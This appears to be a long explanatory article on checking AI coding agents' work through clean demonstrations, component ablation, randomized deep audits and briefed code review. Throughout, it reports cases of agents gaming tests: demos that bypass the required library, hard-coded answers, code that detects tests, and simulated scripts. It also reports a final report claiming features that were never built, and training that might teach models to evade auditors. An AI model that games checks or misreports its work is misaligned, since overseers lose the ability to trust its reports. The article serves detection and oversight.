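| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 68.4 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 69.5 | 58.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 64.9 | 42.3 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 54.9 | 23.5 | 35.8 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are practically tied on the functional tests, but people liked GPT-6 Astra's games far more. Scores from agent playtesting reflected part of this difference, but they were higher for Kimi K3 than for GLM-5.3 on both scales, while people preferred GLM-5.3. One likely reason is that the judging model saw short, silent clips, while the people played whole sessions.

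Bai and colleagues attribute the preferences to how the agents debugged their games. The two GPT agents used about 90% of their debugging commands for full builds, integration tests and live browser checks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 used about 63% of theirs for type checks and isolated unit tests. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears, because live browser checks made up only 8% and 11% of the GPT agents' debugging, compared with 17% for Kimi K3 and 21% for GLM-5.3. Almost the entire difference comes from commands that build and test the project, and four agents are too few to rule out other causes.

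An invoicing company should not settle anything by popular vote, since an attractive screen with a wrong total might win, but it can copy two other features of this design. First, it can use the requirements to list the situations to try before anyone has seen the program. Second, it can label demonstrations that skip the steps a user would take. The playtesting model sometimes sets the game's state directly to reach a situation, and Bai and colleagues mark such moments as "assisted" because they show what the situation is like but not that a player can reach it. Similarly, if an agent opens the refund page on an invoice it has prepared, the demonstration is assisted, and it may still be impossible to get from an imported order to a refund.

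### Whether the delivered component produced it

A demonstration can run on code other than what the company asked for. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) reports this from an experiment with two versions of GitHub's Copilot coding agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The task was to recreate an interactive data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI. The original is written for React, a web framework, and the agents had to deliver a reusable library for Angular, a different web framework. The instructions explicitly called for reusable building blocks, not "monolithic demos".

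The researchers scored the results with 222 browser tests, which operate the table as a user would. A library does nothing on its own, so these tests need a demo application that uses it. Each agent did the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them while it worked, but its instructions called them "a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition left out that warning and some other guidance. Agents that could run the tests saw only each test's name and whether it had passed, not the test code.

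Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library to select rows, sort, resize columns and navigate with the arrow keys.

| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library for at least one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148–189 | not applicable |
| Yes, with the warning | 6 | 161–222 | 2 |
| Yes, without the warning | 6 | 221–222 | 5 |

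In 7 of the 12 runs with access to the tests, the agent put tested behavior directly into the throwaway demo. Across those seven runs, the demo bypassed the library for 20 of 28 features. The library had code that the demo never called for 12 of those 20, and no code for the other 8. One agent delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library, but its final report still listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing".

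Anyone who tried any of these demos would see a table that sorts and resizes correctly, but a developer who installed the library would find that parts of it were missing or had code that no test had ever run. The untested code may work, but the demo doesn't show that it does. Judging by the scores alone would also favor the wrong deliveries, because all seven runs passed at least 221 tests, while the best real library built without the tests passed 189.

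GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in five of its six runs with access. The sixth run took about nine minutes and, without using the tests, produced a real library that passed 161 of them. Claude bypassed the library in two of six runs, both without the warning.

The comparison doesn't fully establish that access to the tests caused the problem. In the six runs without access, the researchers wrote the demos themselves and connected them to the libraries, so no feature could go unused. Features could still be missing, but only one was, in a library that lacked its own arrow-key navigation. This suggests that access makes missing features more likely, at least for these two agents on this one task. The researchers leave open how common the behavior is elsewhere.

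### Disabling the component

The no-op ablation that exposes weak tests can also reveal whether a demo depends on the component it is meant to show. The examiner replaces the component with a version that does nothing but keeps the same name and inputs, so the program still runs, and then repeats the demo. If nothing changes, something else is producing the behavior.

Ma and colleagues disabled column-resizing functions in the libraries from two runs that had passed all 222 tests, 29 of which cover resizing. In the Claude run, they made the function that sets a column's width return without setting anything, and 12 of the 29 tests failed. In the GPT-5.5 run, they disabled the equivalent functions and all 29 tests still passed, because the demo page had its own resizing code.

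Without the Claude run as a control, the 29 passes in the GPT-5.5 run could have meant that the tests did not really check resizing. The run also shows that an examiner should not expect every test to fail, since 17 resizing tests passed even with the width function disabled. The researchers repeated the procedure on all 12 unused features, and no test result changed. When they disabled each of three features that the demo did use, between 7 and 15 tests failed.

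Ablation catches the refund stub in the invoicing program but not the lookup table. The stub is already a no-op, so replacing it with another no-op that returns the same reply changes nothing. Disabling `compute_total` removes the totals of the three sample orders, because its lookup table produces them. Ablation shows which code produces a result, but the examiner still needs to try other inputs to find out whether that code works in general.

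An agent could also make its demo call the library for something trivial, so that the demo crashes without the library. Changing the component's result is a better test in that case. If the examiner makes `compute_total` add 1.00 to every total, the invoice and the accountant's export should both go up by exactly 1.00.

### The right event from the wrong operation

The delivered code may produce the expected event through the wrong operation. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, found an example in a repair to Django, a Python framework for building websites. Programs often collect output in memory and pass it on in batches, and "flushing" passes it on immediately. In one part of Django, calling the flush function had no effect. Gao had two small models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, repair it.

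Django's own test writes "Working...", calls flush, writes "OK", and then checks whether a flush has reached the underlying output. Qwen's repair left the flush function unchanged and made every write flush automatically. The test passed because the two writes had flushed the underlying output.

Gao tested flush by itself by clearing the record of earlier flushes after a write and then calling flush. He also tried an output that can be written to but has no flush function, which the original code supported.

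| Version | Django's test | Flush by itself | Output without a flush function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fails | fails | works |
| Official repair | passes | passes | works |
| Qwen's repair | passes | fails | breaks |
| Devstral's repair | passes | passes | works |

Qwen's repair therefore passed the test without fixing the fault, and it broke something that had worked before. Nothing suggests the model was trying to cheat. The example shows how a faulty repair can pass a test, but one repair by one fairly small model can't show how often that happens.

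Disabling the flush function correctly distinguishes the official repair from Qwen's. The official repair then fails the test, as the original code does, while Qwen's still passes because it never used the function. A quicker check, deleting the call to flush from the test, would have led an examiner to reject a correct repair. Gao found that the official repair also passes without that call, because Python flushes the output when it discards the object.

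The same confusion can arise with invoices. If the program writes the accountant's file whenever it stores an invoice, an examiner who clicks "Export" and finds a file can't tell whether the button created it. The examiner can find out by deleting the file first and checking whether clicking "Export" creates a new one.

### Whether it would happen again

Scripts that agents write to demonstrate a repair can succeed whether or not the repair works. Gao examined five cases in which an agent had written a script that simulated part of the program. All five scripts succeeded both with the agent's repair and on the original, faulty program. When the real code ran instead of the simulation, all five repairs failed. One script loaded the real Django but supplied the data itself, so the code that should have sorted the data never ran. In two cases, the agent submitted its work after the simulation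 had succeeded.

The examiner can detect a demonstration that relies only on earlier work by running it on the version from before the milestone. If it succeeds there too, it is not evidence that the milestone added anything.

A demonstration can also depend on what happened earlier on the same machine. Gao describes a known fault in the compression library zstd, where the decoder requested extra memory the first time it handled an empty input but not after a warm-up. Anyone testing a program already in use would have missed the fault. The mobile half of VISTA had a more basic version of the problem. In 2.9% of submissions, an empty folder replaced the script that sets up the database. Such an application might still work on the agent's machine if a database remains from an earlier attempt, but it cannot create one on another machine.

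### A protocol for the invoicing program

These failures suggest five steps for a demonstration. Suppose the agent has submitted the refund milestone, so the whole invoicing program should now work.

1. **Choose the inputs late.** After the agent submits, the examiner makes up order 3001, with three items at 7.00, one at 19.00 and a 10% discount. By hand, the lines come to 40.00, the discount reduces that to 36.00, and tax brings the total to 43.20.
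2. **Run a clean build.** The examiner installs the program on an empty machine, using only the submitted files and instructions. The agent's own machine, with its databases and running programs, plays no part.
3. **Follow a whole workflow.** The examiner imports order 3001, checks the total, stores the invoice, refunds 13.20 and exports the invoices. The remaining balance should be 30.00. The examiner notes the balance just before and after the refund, and deletes any existing export file before exporting.
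4. **Restart and look again.** The examiner stops the program and starts it again. The invoice, the refund and the balance of 30.00 should still be there.
5. **Disable the claimed component.** On a copy of the program with a fresh database, the examiner replaces the refund function with one that returns "success" and does nothing else, then repeats the workflow. The balance should now stay at 43.20.

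Each step can reveal a fault that the others may miss:

| What the agent delivered | What the examiner sees | Step |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup table | Order 3001 costs 0.00 | 1 |
| A database that exists only on the agent's machine | The program cannot store the invoice | 2 |
| Correct totals with the refund stub | The refund reports "success", but the balance stays at 43.20 | 3 |
| A refund held only in memory | The balance is 30.00, then 43.20 after the restart | 4 |
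| Refund code in the demo page, with the real component unused | The balance is 30.00 even with the component disabled | 5 |

The agent's original submission has both the lookup table and the refund stub, so the demonstration fails at the first total. Before sending the work back, the examiner can still check refunds with sample order 1001, for which the table has the right total. A full refund leaves the order's balance at 24.00 instead of zero, so the agent learns about both faults at once.

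Nobody has measured how many deferred or faked milestones the complete protocol catches. There is still good reason to include each step, because each comes from a documented way in which a demonstration or check misled someone.

The protocol also depends on the examiner using the program as its users will. If the agent's instructions recommend starting a special "demo mode", the examiner should ignore them and start the ordinary program. If the milestone is a library, the examiner should write a small program that uses it, as Ma and colleagues did for the runs that came without a demo. The examiner should also choose an order for each rule in the requirements. Order 3001 is too small for the volume discount, so a program without that discount would pass all five steps.

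### What a working demonstration cannot show

A demonstration can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 1% of orders, a demonstration with five random orders has only about a 5% chance of revealing it. Faults that depend on timing are even harder to trigger. Gao describes one in software from the database company Neon. The program checked that it was not shutting down and then registered a file for deletion. If the shutdown came between those two steps, the program reported that all work was finished and then started deleting files. Gao reproduced the fault by pausing the program between the two steps, while ordinary checks of deletion and shutdown all passed. Even property-based tests must deliberately control timing to find a fault like this.

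A demonstration is weak evidence of security because a cooperative user does what the designers expected. A refund can work perfectly even if any customer can read another customer's invoice by changing the number in the web address. The examiner can try this attack, and should if the requirements mention private invoices, but a few failed attacks do not show that the program is secure.

Two programs can behave identically on screen but differ greatly in how easy they are to maintain. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, each of the three libraries Claude wrote without access to the tests included the file needed to publish it as a package, 10 or 11 files of Claude's own tests, and strict checking of data types. In the six runs with access, none had the package file or any of Claude's own tests, and only one used strict checking. Four of those six runs produced a fully working library that passed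 all 222 browser tests, so no demonstration would have revealed the difference, and an examiner would have had to read the code to find it.

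## Randomized deep audits of single milestones

Some shortcomings are visible only in the code, and few companies can afford to have someone read all of it at every checkpoint. In a randomized deep audit, the examiner runs the usual quick checks on every milestone and picks a few at random to examine in full. The examiner picks only after the agent submits the milestone, so the agent doesn't know while working how closely it will be checked.

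Before the draw, the examiner saves a copy of the submitted code and of the work record, which is the log of the agent's commands, their output and its file edits. A random number generator on a machine that the agent cannot reach then picks a whole number from 1 to 100. For an audit rate of 15%, any number up to 15 means an audit. The examiner should save this material for every milestone, because requesting the work record only before audits would reveal the result of the draw.

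### The steps of one audit

Suppose the draw selects the totals milestone of the invoicing program, for which the agent reported "Totals implemented, all tests passing". The auditor, a person or model that had no part in building it, works through four steps:

1. Rebuild the program from scratch. This is the clean build from the demonstration protocol, without any compiled files or saved results that the agent submitted.
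2. Trace each requirement to code that runs. The auditor triggers the requirements one at a time while a coverage tool records which lines run, and then reads those lines.
3. Compare the report with the work record. For each claim in the report, the auditor looks for the command or edit that supports it.
4. Try inputs that nobody mentioned. These appear in no example, test or report, but the requirements still determine the right answer.

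The second step is enough to expose the lookup table. The requirements to add up the order lines, subtract the discount and add the tax all lead to the same line of code, which looks up an order number.

In the third step, the record contains a run in which three tests passed, so that part of the report is true if the agent didn't change the code or the tests afterwards. The only edit in the record for the claim "Totals implemented" hard-coded three answers. The software that runs the agent has to keep the record, because an agent that keeps its own log can write anything in it.

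The fourth step matters more when the agent has written a real formula. If the requirements allow fractional quantities, the auditor might enter 2.5 hours of work at 40.00. The total with tax should be 120.00, but a program that rounds quantities down to whole numbers will return 96.00.

An auditor can also use any of the earlier techniques, such as mutation testing or disabling a component, and investigate anything that looks odd. This takes hours of an expert's time, so auditors examine only a few milestones this way.

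### The chance of catching a fake

Let q be the probability that the draw selects a given milestone, and d the probability that the auditor recognizes a fake in a milestone that the draw has selected. The examiner catches a particular fake only if both happen, which has probability qd. The fake escapes with probability 1 − qd, and if there are f fakes and their chances are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − qd)<sup>f</sup>. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

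1 − (1 − qd)<sup>f</sup>

With q = 0.15 and d = 0.8, qd is 0.12:

| Faked milestones | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 24 | 95% |

Random audits usually miss a single fake, but they are fairly good at catching an agent that fakes habitually. If each fake has a 12% chance of being caught, an agent will get through about seven fakes on average before being caught on the eighth (1 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 8.3).

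Randomized deep audits suit long projects best. The invoicing program has only five milestones, so at an audit rate of 15% there is a 44% chance that none of them is audited. The chance that the audits expose at least one of its two fakes is 23%. Raising the rate to 50% increases that chance to 64%, but the company must then audit half of the milestones on average.

A company can estimate d, the probability that an audit catches a fake, by planting known fakes among the milestones it sends for audit and counting how many the auditor finds. If the auditor finds 16 of 20, d is about 0.8 for fakes of that kind, though fakes that an agent writes may be harder to spot.

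The independence assumption is slightly optimistic, because an agent may use the same trick every time, and the auditor may not recognize it. If the auditor always recognizes four out of five kinds of fake, and the agent picks one kind at random and sticks to it, the chance of catching at least one of five fakes is 44% instead of 47%. More importantly, that chance can't exceed 80%, even if the auditor examines every milestone.

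A company could also audit a fixed number of milestones, such as exactly three out of 20. If five are fake, this gives a slightly better chance of catching at least one, 50%. But an agent that has counted three audits knows that nobody will examine the rest, so it is safer to decide randomly and separately whether to audit each milestone.

### When the threat itself prevents faking

Catching fakes is one purpose of an audit, and discouraging them is another. Let g be what the agent gains from faking a milestone, and L what it loses if the auditor finds out, both in the same unit, such as hours of work or points of reward. The expected loss is qdL, so faking doesn't pay if

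qdL > g

With qd = 0.12, the loss L must be more than 8.3 times the gain g to deter the agent from skipping work. Sending the milestone back is not nearly enough. If the agent only has to do the work it skipped, L is about equal to g, and the expected loss is only 12% of the gain.

The number of fakes that audits catch is a poor measure of how many they deter, because audits that deterred every fake would find none. Deterrence also depends on the agent knowing about the audits and responding to them, whereas an audit can catch a fake even if the agent doesn't know about it.

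Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, derived the same condition for a large population, such as people applying for benefits. Each applicant belongs to one category but can claim another. In their worked example, the low category pays 1, the high category pays 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the high one is 4. Lying gains 1, so everyone in the low category lies when the audit probability is below 1 ÷ 4, or 25%, and nobody does when it is higher.

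Audits in this model always detect a lie. If they detected only 80% of lies, the threshold would rise to about 31%. The jump from universal lying to universal honesty also depends on everyone knowing the audit probability and making the same calculation. A real population would change more gradually. Still, the example shows that audits can take substantial resources and deter nobody.

Two other results apply to checkpoints. Doubling the penalty allows half the audit rate with the same behavior. And a fixed audit budget can fail when there is too much to audit. In the example, if the budget covers fewer than a quarter of the applicants and every applicant claims the high category, each faces an audit risk below 25%, so everyone in the low category gains by lying. Similarly, a team that can do three audits a week might deter faking when agents submit ten milestones a week but not when they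 submit 50.

### Whether the threat works on an AI agent

Audits can influence an agent only if it knows about them. The company should state the audit rate in the task instructions for every session, because an agent usually starts without memory of earlier ones. The statement might help as an instruction even without a penalty. In Matter's experiment with missing software packages, a rule against substitutes made fabricated successes less common, though breaking it carried no penalty.

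Over a long project, an agent that keeps notes may stop believing the stated audit rate. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can carry out many audits. With each period that passes without an audit, the firm thinks it more likely that the inspector can't. Under the paper's conditions, a long enough period without audits leads the firm to violate the rules, even if the inspector is trying as hard as possible.

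Suppose an agent considers audit rates of 30% and 5% equally likely, which gives an expected rate of 17.5%. After ten milestones without an audit, the lower rate is about 21 times as likely as the higher one, and the expected rate has fallen to 6%. In Lukyanov's model, an audit that finds nothing can interrupt this decline because it shows that the inspector is still active. The examiner should therefore tell the agent about clean audits as well as failed ones.

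It is much less clear that the agent bears the loss. The session that produced the fake may have ended by the time the audit is over, in which case a new session has to do the repair and only the company loses time. Even within one session, a language model has no personal time to lose, though it may have a limited budget of time or text.

Audits influence a model more directly when a developer uses their results to reward or penalize it during training, because the expected loss then shapes the model's behavior whether or not it ever reasons about audits. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 70% of the time and earns one point when it does. A fake earns one point unless the auditor catches it, which happens 12% of the time. With no penalty, faking earns 0.88 points on average and honest work earns 0.70. The developer has to deduct more than 1.5 points for a caught fake before honest work earns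 more.

Because 88% of the fakes still earn the full reward, such training may teach the model to produce the kinds of fake that auditors miss, which would lower d. A company that rents a finished model usually cannot train it, so most companies do not have this option.

The remaining condition is that the agent cannot predict the draw. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, while an auditor checks four rounds chosen at random. When the company knew which four, it reported honestly in those and inflated the figure in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it. When the draw was secret, the auditor caught the company in all 30 simulated runs if it inflated the figure every round. The auditor also caught a company that guessed the four rounds and was honest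 only in those.

The record is perfect because these companies cheated often. A company that inflated its figure only once in 12 rounds would have had a two-thirds chance of escaping detection. The companies in the benchmark also follow fixed rules and have no gains or losses to weigh, so the result is evidence about secrecy, not deterrence.

The same simulation shows why missing evidence should count against a milestone. One company based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, which widened the auditor's margin of error from about 3 percentage points to 10. Its figure was inflated by 5 points but passed every audit under all three fixed schedules. A rule requiring a minimum sample size caught the problem at the first audit, though it would also flag a company that had few cases for legitimate reasons. The equivalent rule for a coding agent is to treat a gap in the work record as a finding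 unless the examiner can explain it.

So a typical company that hires an agent can control only whether the agent knows the audit policy and whether the draw stays secret. It makes sense to choose the audit rate based on the fakes it will catch and to treat any deterrence as a bonus.

### How audits have changed people's behavior

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities for deep audits by public lottery, sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for one or two weeks. The auditors check accounts and visit building sites to see whether the work exists. Some of their findings closely resemble deferred and faked work, such as public works that the municipality has paid for but not finished, or receipts from companies that exist only on paper.

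The lottery sometimes draws the same municipality twice, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) could compare municipalities audited for the first time with others in the same lottery that had been audited before. Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the municipalities that had been audited before. Mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork, did not differ measurably between the two groups.

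Both groups faced the same chance of a future audit, so the 8% is the effect of having already gone through one and excludes any deterrent effect the lottery had on everyone. A mayor who knew the true odds would have had little reason to change after an audit, and Avis and colleagues conclude that mayors were learning how large the risk was. The chance of an audit averaged 1.3% per lottery, but over a four-year term it ranged from 8.6% to 26.4% depending on the state, and the number of lotteries was hard to predict. Mayors also seem to have learned from their neighbors. Each additional audited neighbor reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with a local AM radio station but had no such effect in places without local media.

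An agent without memory would not learn in this way. The finding on mismanagement applies more easily to agents, because a threat can change deliberate behavior but does little to prevent errors that go unnoticed by whoever makes them. An agent that overlooks the discount rule will keep overlooking it at any audit rate.

The effect of the Brazilian audits also depended heavily on who bore the loss. An earlier audit raised the likelihood of legal action by 20%, and in Avis and colleagues' model the fear of legal costs explains 72% of the fall in corruption. But Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* studied the officials who work under the mayors and found a short-run improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. This surprised Ferrali and Kim, because the law sets severe penalties for officials too.

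A related experiment is closer to a checkpoint with an announced audit rate. In May 2009, the Brazilian audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. Litschig and Zamboni (2011), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, found that raising the audit risk by about 20 percentage points reduced the share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption by about 15 points. They found no sign of an effect on the quality of health services or on whether cash benefits went to eligible people. Announced random audits can therefore deter misconduct, at least where auditors can find hard evidence of it.

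Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of a nearly certain audit. In 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with public money, the usual chance of a government audit was about 4%. Olken chose some of the villages at random and told them before construction began that they would definitely be audited.

He measured the theft independently of the government's auditors. His engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to see how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyed local prices and wages. They also built four short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost without theft. On average, 24% of the reported spending was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced this by about 8 percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing in the villages that expected one.

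That result shows that a high q achieves little on its own. The government's auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found proof of theft, so d was low for the offense that mattered. Prosecutions were rare, so L was also small, although the auditors did read out their findings at a village meeting. Digging up the road is a better model for a deep audit of software, because the finished surface of either one hides how much work was done underneath.

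People also shifted to things that the audits covered less. In Olken's villages, officials who expected an audit gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that public buyers in Chile used auctions less after audits. Auditors carried out more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract and found twice as many infractions, so the more transparent procedure looked worse. An auditor of software can make the same mistake by counting faults. A milestone with a detailed work record and many tests offers more to criticize than one with neither, so counting failures as a share of the checks would be fairer.

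### Choosing milestones at random or by risk

Extra inspections assigned at random raised factories' compliance only slightly in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories, and the extra inspections had to be assigned at random within that group. The sample was 960 plants, according to J-PAL's project summary of the same name.

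Inspectors found more extreme polluters when they chose which factories to visit than when the visits were random. They chose to visit half of the factories less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information. The factor of three comes from a simulation, but they observed the weak effect of the random visits directly.

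An examiner can also use information from the checkpoint to set audit rates. A milestone deserves a higher rate if it has a large gap between visible and held-out test results, surprisingly few mutants, an incomplete work record, or the signs that briefed reviewers look for. A milestone that many later ones depend on also deserves a higher rate, because a fake there does more damage.

Suppose a project has 20 milestones and the company has the budget for three audits, each with an 80% chance of detecting a fake. Five milestones look risky, with a 40% chance of being faked, and the other 15 have a 5% chance. The expected number of fakes is 2.75. The last column shows the results if the agent learns the audit policy and places the same expected number of fakes among the 15 safe-looking milestones instead.

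| Where the three audits go | Fakes caught on average | If the agent moves its fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with equal probability | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Only to the risky five | 0.96 | 0 |
| Two to the risky five, one to the others | 0.68 | 0.15 |

Auditing only the risky milestones works best if the agent doesn't adapt, but is useless if it adapts completely. The mixed policy catches twice as many faked milestones as uniform selection when the agent doesn't adapt, and still catches some when it adapts completely. If agents have little chance to learn the policy, it seems right to audit risky milestones much more often than others, as long as every milestone has some chance of an audit.

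The deterrence condition also favors unequal rates. The audit rate q must exceed g ÷ (dL), so a milestone needs a higher rate if faking it saves more work. If the penalty for a caught fake is equivalent to 20 hours of work and d is 0.8, the rate has to exceed 12.5% for a milestone where faking saves two hours and 50% for one where it saves eight. Similarly, under the best policies in Das and colleagues' simulations, the highest claims are audited most and the lowest hardly at all, since nobody gains by making a low claim. In some cases, when most applicants really are in the high category, the best policy is to let the rest lie, because audits would use more resources than they save.

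Uniform selection gives a direct estimate of how common fakes are, an advantage that a company should not give up entirely. If audits find that 5% of randomly chosen milestones are fake and d is 0.8, the true rate is about 6%. With unequal audit rates, the company has to weight each finding by 1 ÷ q, so a fake found at an audit rate of 40% counts as 2.5 fakes and one found at 10% counts as 10. Milestones with no chance of an audit contribute nothing to the estimate.

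A small number of random audits gives only a rough estimate of how often work is faked. If 20 audits find no fakes, a true fake rate as high as 17% is still compatible with the results at the 95% confidence level.

The team that built a milestone should not choose its auditor. Gujarat changed its rules for environmental auditors in 2015, after a separate experiment in which factories under an improved audit scheme cut their emissions. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programs, the state now assigns auditors to factories at random and has someone double-check their work. A company can do the same by having a second auditor repeat a few audits without seeing the first result.

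### What to do after finding a fake

One confirmed fake should make the company more suspicious of the agent's other milestones. Suppose the company knows from experience that nine agents in ten fake 2% of their milestones and one in ten fakes 30%. Before any audit, the expected share of fakes is 4.8%. If a random audit then finds a fake, the chance that the agent is one of those that fake 30% rises from 10% to 62.5%, and the expected share of fakes among its other milestones rises to about 20%. In a project with 19 other milestones, the company should expect nearly four of them to be fake, instead of about one.

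Once an audit finds a faked milestone, earlier acceptances are no longer strong evidence that the work was done, and the company should reopen them. Since this is expensive, a second auditor should first confirm that the milestone was faked, because an honest mistake would be much weaker evidence of problems in the others. The quickest next step is to search all accepted code for the same trick. For example, someone who has found one table of stored answers can look for others in minutes.

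The company then has to deal with the milestones connected to the fake. In the invoicing program, replacing the lookup table with the real formula corrects future invoices, but those already stored and exported still have the wrong totals, so the company also has to recalculate the stored invoices and send the accountant a new file. It should stop the agent from building further until this is done, since new work built on faulty work fails more often.

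The company then runs deep audits on the remaining accepted milestones, starting with the ones that would do the most harm if they were fake. If there are too many, it can audit a random half first, then the rest if it finds another fake. The saved copies of the code and work records make this possible, because the agent cannot go back and fix its earlier submissions.

The audit rate for new milestones should rise too. One of Burnat and Davidson's policies audits every remaining round after the first suspicious one. Against a simulated company that always inflated its figure, this halved the misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with a fixed schedule, but it took eight audits instead of four. It also did nothing about the four rounds before the first audit, so earlier milestones need auditing as well as later ones. When the simulated company knew the dates of the regular audits, it reported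 accurately on those dates and the extra audits never began.

The repaired milestone should get another full audit, whether or not the random draw selects it. For the other milestones, the company can return to the normal audit rate once enough clean audits have restored its confidence. In the example with good and bad agents, with d = 0.8, it takes 11 clean audits in a row to bring the chance that the agent is bad back down to the original 10%.

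## Reviewers briefed to look for deferred work

Tests and demonstrations show how a milestone behaves on the inputs someone tried. A reviewer can also read the code, but may not know what to look for if asked only to "review this". The refund stub in the invoicing program could easily pass such a review, because `return "success"` is valid, tidy code. It is wrong only because the program is required to issue a refund.

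A briefed reviewer gets the requirements, the agent's report and the work record as well as the code. The briefing lists signs of deferred and faked work, and the reviewer must mark each one as present, absent or unchecked. The briefing also defines what counts as a finding, such as a line of code together with an input that gives the wrong result.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete briefing of this kind. The reviewer is a model that examines solutions to coding benchmarks that have passed the official tests. It must treat a pass as "a starting hypothesis, never a conclusion".

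### Signs to look for

Most of the signs in this table come from that briefing. The examples are from the invoicing program.

| Sign | Example | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded expected values | `totals = {1001: 24.00, 1002: 78.00}` | Search the code for values that also appear in the tests |
| Branches keyed to test inputs | `if discount == 0.10: total *= 0.9`, with no code for other discounts | Try a 12% discount |
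| Code that detects the tests | `if "PYTEST_CURRENT_TEST" in os.environ:` | Run the same input outside the tests |
| Blanket error handling that imitates the right exception | Every failure in the refund code becomes `RefundTooLarge` | Try a refund that should succeed |
| A few working entry points over missing functions | Importing a CSV file works, but importing a spreadsheet stops with `NotImplementedError` | Try every function and option that the requirements name |
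| Skipped tests | `@pytest.mark.skip("flaky")` above the refund test | Compare the number of tests that ran with the number in the files |
| Swallowed errors | `except Exception: pass` around the line that saves an invoice | Stop the database and try to save |
| Claims with no matching command | "Export tested", but the work record has no export | Find the command behind each claim |

Imitated exceptions are easy to miss. Suppose a refund larger than the invoice must stop with a `RefundTooLarge` error, and the agent writes this:

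```python
def refund(invoice_id, amount):
    try:
        invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
        invoice.apply_refund(amount)
    except Exception:
        raise RefundTooLarge
```

The agent never wrote `apply_refund`, so the call always crashes, and the last two lines turn every crash into `RefundTooLarge`. A visible test that tries to refund 500.00 on order 1001 passes, but a refund of 5.00 fails with the same error. This is why the reviewer should try a refund that ought to work.

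A sign of deferred work is a reason to look closer, but it seldom proves anything alone. A 20% tax rate can appear in both the code and the tests of a correct program, and programmers sometimes skip tests for good reasons. Yao and colleagues have their reviewer judge each value that the code shares with the tests, because a zero is usually harmless but an exact expected output often isn't.

In one of the blatant cases they found, a test checked only that one piece of compressed data was smaller than another. The agent cut off the end of the data to make it short enough, under the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible", so it was no longer a valid compressed file.

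In a case that is harder to judge, the website Open Library needed a function that moves readers' notes from one book record to another and counts the notes it cannot move because of a conflict. The official test had exactly one conflict, and the agent's code returned the constant 1 however many there were. The constant looks like a hard-coded answer, though an honest agent might have written the same line because the task description also mentioned recording "one failure". A separate fault settled the matter, because the code also failed to move notes that had no conflict, which the task clearly required.

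### Findings that come with a test

A reviewer given a list of signs of deferred work may flag sound code that happens to match them. To limit false alarms, Yao and colleagues require a test for every serious finding. The test must fail on the agent's solution and pass on a reference solution, and a finding without one counts only as a note. A second model then compares the test with the task description and rejects the test if it checks for something the description doesn't require.

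This procedure rejected 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 solutions that had passed their official tests. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, which contributed only 28 solutions. The rejected solutions include honest mistakes and overlooked cases, so these percentages are not rates of faked work.

One rejected solution is an example of deferred work. The task was to make Navidrome, a music server, store each album's image files. The agent wrote the code that finds the images and added a field for them to the program, but never created the database column to hold them. The official test checked only that the program had found the file `cover.jpg`.

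Reading the particular solution seems to matter a great deal. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also had a model write extra tests from the task description, the existing tests and the reference solution, before it had seen any agent's work. Those tests caught only 13.4% of the solutions that the full review rejected. Many faults are in details that nobody would think to test in advance. One task required a program to send secure cookies only over HTTPS, but an agent also permitted a second type of connection. However, the comparison covers only solutions that the full review rejected, so it leaves out any faults that the review missed.

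Adding reviews of up to three randomly chosen solutions per task, and running the resulting tests on all the others, raised the share to 72.4%. But about half of the solutions that this shortcut rejected had passed the full review. The researchers mostly blame vague task descriptions, which allowed several reasonable readings, so a test that fairly exposes a fault in one solution can be unfair to another.

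A company usually has no reference solution to run the tests on, so the reviewer has to derive each expected result from the requirements. Someone should check that derivation before sending the milestone back. This is easy for an invoice total and harder for a vaguely worded feature.

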